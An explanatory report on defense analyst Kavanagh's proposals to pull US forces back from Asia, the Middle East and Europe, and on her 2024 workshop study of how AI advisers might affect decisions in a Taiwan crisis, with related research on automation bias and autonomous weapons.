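Kavanagh and Caldwell treated Asia as the most important region and wanted to free ships, aircraft and air defenses for use there, even while reducing the number of troops. A few months later, in *America shouldn’t pivot to Asia*, Kavanagh (2025) criticized the shift of attention to the region that Barack Obama announced in 2011. In October 2026 she published *The case for pulling U.S. military back from the first island chain* and *America's commitment to Taiwan is a liability* within two days of each other, according to her Defense Priorities profile.

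### Would a pullback invite an attack?

Denny Roy, a senior fellow at the East-West Center in Honolulu, gave the most direct reply, answering an article Kavanagh wrote for the Lowy Institute. He objected to her claim that US forces near China may be adding to the tension. In his view, the United States was reacting to China, which had expanded its military without facing any visible threat and was enforcing unlawful claims against its neighbors. He suggested that China may be a "greedy state", the theorists' term for one that expands for domestic reasons rather than out of fear, and that such a state would treat a US withdrawal as an opportunity.

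Roy also found her choice of bases inconsistent. In the article he was answering, she proposed keeping some forces in the Philippines, where US missiles in northern Luzon can threaten Chinese warships, but leaving South Korea and Australia to defend themselves, although US forces there pose little threat to China. Her plan with Caldwell is less drastic for South Korea and Australia. In the Brookings paper, Kavanagh also addresses part of the problem in the Philippines by proposing to move US soldiers away from Luzon and remove the Typhon, a launcher whose missiles can reach deep into China. The plan with Caldwell would have kept the one Typhon system already there.

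Her main answer on deterrence is that forces that cannot survive the start of a war do little to prevent one. China could destroy aircraft, runways and munitions on Okinawa within days. She and Caldwell cited Stacie Pettyjohn, Andrew Metrick and Becca Wasser, who wrote in War on the Rocks in 2022 that Kadena, the main US air base on Okinawa, is a particularly bad place to keep many aircraft. But the three analysts wanted US forces to disperse so they could absorb an attack and keep fighting. Their findings support moving aircraft off Kadena but offer much weaker support for Kavanagh's larger conclusion that the United States should stay out of a war over Taiwan.

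Kharis Templeman (2026), writing in the same Brookings series, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. He argued that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to go to war to change Taiwan's status, so there is still room to keep the peace. He wanted the United States to make its commitment more credible by stating plainly which vital interests it has in Taiwan.

Kavanagh does not claim to know that a withdrawal would make war less likely. She acknowledged that Taiwan might respond by seeking a nuclear weapon, or that China might see a chance to attack, though an invasion would still be very difficult. She thought Beijing would probably become more patient if its chances of unification did not seem to be shrinking. Even if Roy is right about China's motives, her conclusion can stand, because she would accept the loss of Taiwan. Roy would have to show that the loss would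 harm the United States more than a war would. He says little about that in his reply, beyond the alarm it would cause in Japan and elsewhere.

Some critics think she concedes too much to the other side. The Libertarian Institute's *Even Realists Overstate the ‘China Threat’* (2025) welcomed the warning about a war that she and Wertheim gave, but criticized them for still taking American primacy for granted.

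### Bases within range of Iran

Kavanagh and Caldwell argued that US troops in the Middle East create much of the danger they are supposed to guard against. Iran has no missile that can reach the United States, so it can mainly threaten Americans stationed nearby. In June 2025, after US strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran fired on Al-Udeid Air Base in Qatar. The attack caused no casualties, but the United States had already moved most of its aircraft to safety.

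Their plan would withdraw all 13,500 troops from Kuwait and close Al-Udeid, which had about 10,000. Forces would also leave Syria and Iraq, and about 1,000 of the 3,000 troops in Jordan would stay. A submarine with cruise missiles would patrol the region in place of a near-constant carrier presence. The plan's country figures add up to about 48,000 troops, more than its stated total of 40,000. By that count, about 20,000 would remain, which is just over 40 percent rather than a third.

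Caldwell and Kavanagh (2025), in *The Iran strike shows we don’t need bases in the Middle East*, pointed out that the bombers in the June attack flew from Missouri and a submarine launched the cruise missiles. That shows the United States can carry out a single raid without large local bases, but it is weaker evidence about a long campaign, such as the one that began the following February, in which US forces made more than 13,000 strikes.

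The 2026 war bore out Kavanagh's warning about exposed bases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Rising U.S. Casualties in the Iran War Should Force a Rethink* counted seventeen US deaths and about 500 injuries, the vast majority from attacks on bases in the region. Her warning that troops abroad can drag the United States into someone else's conflict fits the war less well, because Washington chose to start it. Kavanagh had written in 2025 that only an invasion and full occupation could permanently end Iran's path to a nuclear weapon.

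By August 2026 the Defense Priorities proposal had gone further. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon weighing smaller U.S. military presence in Gulf once Iran war ends* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report, described a plan to close bases near Iran and gather forces from the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Bahrain at safer sites such as Prince Sultan Air Base, near Riyadh. Distance offers only partial protection, since an Iranian attack in July killed four US service members in Jordan, which is farther from Iran than Riyadh is.

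In October 2026 Kavanagh published the paper *An access-only posture for the Middle East*. Access here means permission to use another country's ports and airfields when needed, without keeping troops there permanently. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, notes that US officials were already describing their Gulf strategy in terms of access in 1980, and that permanent deployments followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait ten years later. Kavanagh had earlier said in The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Has 40,000 Troops in the Middle East* that air and naval forces could return to Gulf bases in an emergency if the host countries agreed.

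That condition is the weak point, because a government could refuse access just when Washington needed it. The Reagan Foundation's *US Presence and Posture in a Post-Epic Fury Middle East* reports that some Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia, at first restricted US use of their bases during the 2026 war. But thousands of US troops were stationed in the region at the time, so a permanent presence did not guarantee access either.

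Others who want to change the bases would keep more forces in the region. The Reagan Foundation favors long-term use of the more distant sites that US forces occupied during the war. *Keep U.S. Forces in the Middle East but Move Them to Israel* (2026), from the pro-Israel defense institute JINSA, proposes keeping the wartime force until Iran verifiably meets its nuclear obligations, then centering a smaller force on Ovda Air Base in Israel. JINSA argues that Iran will use threats to shipping as leverage unless enough US forces are close by. Kavanagh and Caldwell had considered disrupted shipping a limited problem for the United States, which depends little on trade through the region, though they accepted that it could raise oil prices.

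### Ukraine and NATO

Kavanagh sees Russia's slow progress in Ukraine as evidence that it could not overrun much of Europe. She and Caldwell also wrote that the United States helped cause the war by breaking commitments to Russia not to expand NATO. Whether such commitments existed is disputed, since NATO never signed a treaty promising not to expand. In October 2026 she published *A long-term plan to secure peace for Ukraine*, and she has discussed Ukraine's defense after a ceasefire on a podcast for ECFR, a European foreign policy institute.

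She wants Europe to take full responsibility for its own defense. The cuts in the 2025 plan would return US forces there to roughly their 2013 level, and the ground force might fall to 20,000 over the next decade. In an ECFR article on Estonia, one of the NATO members most exposed to Russia, she argued that weakened Russian forces and stronger European cooperation gave the alliance reason to be reassured but not complacent.

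### Influence on policy

US policy has moved in some of the directions Kavanagh recommended. The administration announced in 2026 that it was withdrawing thousands of troops from Germany and Poland, and Colby's office began a review of US forces in NATO that is due to finish in December. In the Gulf, officials were considering whether to pull troops back from the bases Iran had damaged. The National's *Pentagon weighs changes to US 'force posture' in Middle East and Europe* (2026) reported in September that officials had decided neither question.

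None of this shows that officials acted on her advice. In its report on the Gulf, which Defense Priorities lists as featuring Kavanagh and Caldwell, The Washington Post described the organization's proposal but did not say that the Pentagon had used it. The two had built their 2025 plan around the administration's stated priorities, so some agreement was likely. The war also gave the Pentagon a strong reason to reconsider its Gulf bases.

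On Taiwan, *The Loneliest Island* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reported that a few experts and policymakers, including some in the administration, wanted the United States to walk away from what Kavanagh and Wertheim had called an "unwinnable war". Her view was therefore part of the debate within the administration, though this does not show that those officials got it from her.

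## What has she said about AI in crises and war?

Kavanagh has said little about artificial intelligence. Her profile at Just Security, an online forum on law and security, lists her research subjects as military strategy, force structure and budgets, the defense industry, and deployments and interventions, but not AI. Her main work on AI is a 2024 article about a crisis over Taiwan, which she wrote with Christopher Chivvis, director of Carnegie's American Statecraft Program, shortly before she left Carnegie. In 2026, she also made a few remarks to a reporter about robot soldiers.

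### The Taiwan workshop

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, imagined a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and convened experts on technology and the region to discuss how AI would affect the response. In the scenario, the National Security Council, where the president's most senior officials discuss foreign and military policy, had an AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The scenario also included intelligence that China had let an AI system make decisions on its own.

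Chivvis (2024), in *Is AI the Future of National Security?*, called the exercise a simulation, but it was a workshop, not a controlled experiment. Chivvis and Kavanagh described no comparison group that faced the same blockade without AI. They did not report how many experts took part, who they were, when they met or how the discussion ran, and they did not always separate the experts' views from their own conclusions. Their findings are therefore hypotheses, though other researchers have run experiments relevant to several of them.

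### Would AI speed up a decision?

Defense officials often promote AI as a way to decide faster, as Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, did in November 2023. Chivvis and Kavanagh agreed that AI could save analysts time by sorting large amounts of data. But AI systems also produce data, which officials must then authenticate and weigh. When the experts in the workshop received their AI assistant, they immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts at the table. The assistant gave them another opinion to consider, which they did not automatically trust.

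Doubt about how an adversary is using AI could cause further delay. Chivvis and Kavanagh gave the example of a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, which China might release to suggest that it had already won. US officials would have to determine whether it was real, knowing that China could make a convincing fake. Meanwhile, public outrage could lead Congress to demand a tougher response. Even if analysts then proved the video false, it might be too late to calm the public, and the president would have fewer options. The video could do this damage even if no official believed it, much as disinformation does in Kavanagh's work on Truth Decay.

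Chivvis and Kavanagh thought the public outcry and the uncertainty would together slow the decision. But the outcry could also speed it up, because a president under enough pressure might act before the analysts had finished.

Christopher Whyte, a security scholar at Virginia Commonwealth University, has tested how AI affects people's behavior in a crisis. According to the university's Wilder School, he ran two large simulations comparing military and policy professionals who had no AI, AI as a decision aid, or AI with authority to make decisions. When AI was in charge of several parts of the crisis, participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much more as people usually do in a crisis. These results only partly support the workshop's finding, because the assistant in the workshop only gave advice.

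The type of decision also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Maven combines data from many sources and helps identify targets, and it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Trained staff choose targets many times with a familiar tool, whereas deciding whether to break a blockade is a rare political choice, made by officials who might never have used their AI adviser before.

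### An adviser nobody wants to contradict

Groupthink is the tendency of a group under pressure to settle on one view without testing alternatives. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought an AI assistant could counter it by suggesting options that no one had raised or by arguing against the preferred plan. A wider range of options could also keep officials from fixating on the first proposal they heard or favoring the most recent one. This would take time, but they thought the delay might be worthwhile if it led to better decisions.

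But if officials trusted the assistant too much, it could make groupthink worse. One expert in the workshop compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. An intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge a system that colleagues considered all-knowing, especially when time was short, and the group could converge on the system's answer. Chivvis and Kavanagh warned that keeping a human in the loop, by requiring a person to approve the machine's decisions, might not prevent this, because the person might simply approve whatever the system recommended.

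Researchers call such overreliance automation bias. To see whether future officers are prone to it, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification exercise in May 2025. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers found the cadets less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

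Senior officers also seem to be selective about which systems they trust. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, he had them judge systems with varying features to estimate how much each feature mattered. They trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight.

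Both studies are evidence against the idea that military people defer to machines automatically. But neither reproduces a meeting in which challenging the machine also means challenging senior colleagues who believe it. Lushenko's result may add to the concern about humans in the loop. If human control makes officers trust a system more, having a person with only nominal control could encourage the deference it is supposed to prevent. Better technology would not necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

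### The agency that builds it

Chivvis and Kavanagh also expected AI advisers to change the balance of power within the government. An AI system reflects its developers' assumptions, so one built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere. The agencies with the most money are likely to build the most capable systems. If the Defense Department had the best one, it could gain even more influence over decisions in a crisis.

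This fits Kavanagh's wider complaint that the United States neglects its nonmilitary tools. The argument is plausible, but she and Chivvis reported nothing from the workshop to support it.

It also leaves out the private companies that now supply much of the technology. Erskine and Miller, in *Computer says, “war”* (2026), describe how Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed in late 2024 to make their models available to US government agencies through defense-industry partners. These suppliers can set their own terms, so an agency's budget does not give it full control over an AI adviser. Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) reported that Anthropic had refused to ease its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Defense Department had then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

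### Is a person or a machine deciding in Beijing?

The most dangerous possibility Chivvis and Kavanagh considered was misperception, or misreading what an adversary intends or can do. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to see the actions of others as more centralized, coordinated and intentional than they are. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that overconfidence in AI's accuracy could make this worse.

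They asked the experts to suppose that US officials had intelligence indicating that China had removed people from part of its decision process. A government might do this, and let its adversary know, to make a threat more believable, because its leaders could not easily back down if a machine would respond automatically. But the experts could not tell whether a person or an AI system had chosen each Chinese move, so they found China's intentions very hard to interpret.

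For example, a malfunction could lead to war. If a software fault caused a Chinese system to fire on a US ship, officials in Washington who assumed the system was working as designed would see the attack as deliberate and might retaliate. Chinese leaders, who ordered no attack, might then see the retaliation as unprovoked. Signals meant to calm the crisis could fail in the same way, because US officials might mistake a pause ordered by China's leaders for the routine output of a machine.

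Chivvis and Kavanagh supported this argument with a 2022 study by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*. The study included two survey experiments in which US national security experts read about an accident that killed American troops. The experts considered the accident more deserving of retaliation when it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators.

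Chivvis and Kavanagh wrote that the experiment "found just this," but its result does not exactly match their claim. Because the deaths were accidental, the result suggests that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, but it does not show that they mistake those errors for deliberate attacks. Either reaction could cause escalation, but they call for different responses. Proof of a malfunction could correct a mistaken belief about China's intentions, but it might not satisfy someone who thinks China should be punished for using an unreliable weapon.

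Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when humans had, a result the 2024 article does not mention. This fits the workshop participants' caution about their assistant and suggests that AI could restrain a government in one part of a crisis while provoking it in another.

Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, also found restraint. Participants became wary of overstepping and less willing to be assertive when they saw AI shaping important developments in a crisis, but not when AI was absent or served as a limited aid. Whyte's article describes the participants as decision-makers from across the United States, while a VCU Wilder School account of his research gives a total of almost 700 emergency and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany,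 Britain and Slovenia.

The type of crisis may explain why one experiment found more support for retaliation and the other found more caution. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts responded to the deaths of American troops, while Whyte's participants faced interference by a foreign government.

### Training and agreed rules

The first of two remedies Chivvis and Kavanagh proposed was training. Officials who had used AI tools before a crisis would know where the tools work well and where they fail, and could use them quickly when time was short. Teaching officials about an adversary's AI systems could also help them interpret its actions.

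The results from West Point are encouraging but do not prove that training works. Kahn and colleagues did not randomly assign people to West Point, so the cadets may have differed from the public in ways other than their training. The researchers acknowledged that they could not definitively attribute the results to training. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey.

Whyte's results are less encouraging. Participants' level of training affected how they responded to AI, but the caution disappeared among those who believed that AI could fully replace their work, and education did little to make their decisions more prudent. Training may help least with the overconfident officials who most concerned Chivvis and Kavanagh. Whyte concluded from his other simulations that experience with a technology is not enough, because a new tool also creates uncertainty about who is in command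 and who is morally responsible.

The second remedy was a set of international norms for military AI, similar to an arms control regime. If the United States and China agreed on acceptable uses, each would have less reason to guess what the other's systems were doing. Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledged several obstacles:

- The countries would have to agree on principles and find a way to check compliance.
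- Private companies, not governments, lead the development of AI.
- The technology changes quickly.
- The United States and China have strained relations and limited dialogue.

The United States and China had held preliminary talks on AI in May 2024, but Chivvis and Kavanagh expected slow progress. They wanted the United States to work with willing partners in the meantime, though they thought a regime without China would have little effect.

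Checking compliance would be especially difficult for the danger they described, because inspectors can count missile launchers but cannot easily tell whether a person or a machine approved an order. A government that wanted to make its threats more believable by removing people from its decisions would also have a reason to reject the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 practitioners, and its announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, reports that they lacked confidence in current or proposed measures to constrain AI.

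### Robot soldiers

By late 2026 the US military was using AI extensively to find targets, but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identified eight bottlenecks to wider adoption. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April that Pentagon staff did not yet use language models every day. But by September he was warning that US troops should expect autonomous systems to hunt them, according to *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026).

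Kavanagh commented on such weapons in Charlie Campbell's *Rise of the AI Soldiers*, which TIME published in March 2026. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), the version in the magazine's international edition, focused on the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot that the company Foundation is testing for combat support and reconnaissance, including in Ukraine. Supporters say such robots could reduce human casualties.

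Kavanagh called the move toward automation "a slippery slope." She said the appeal of having "humans out of the loop is extremely high" and that the lack of transparency between opponents created further concerns. The experts in the workshop faced a similar lack of transparency, since they did not know whether a machine was making China's decisions.

A gradual slide also describes the problem better than a simple choice between having people in or out of the loop. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a similar point in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), arguing that the important question is how autonomous a weapon is.

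Kavanagh also told TIME, "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." Her quote follows Campbell's argument that sending an unmanned submersible to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would seem less confrontational than sending a warship, and that China might see less risk in sinking it. Each side could then take steps that seemed safe but led to a full war. Kavanagh's quoted remarks do not mention Taiwan or submersibles.

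Her point is strongest before a war begins, when the prospect of casualties can discourage leaders from sending troops. Once fighting starts, deaths can lead to more violence. In her dissertation, Kavanagh found that civilian deaths early in the Second Intifada were followed by harder public attitudes and more killing on both sides. Robots could therefore make it easier to start a conflict but also give each side less reason to retaliate, since destroying a machine may provoke less anger than killing a person.
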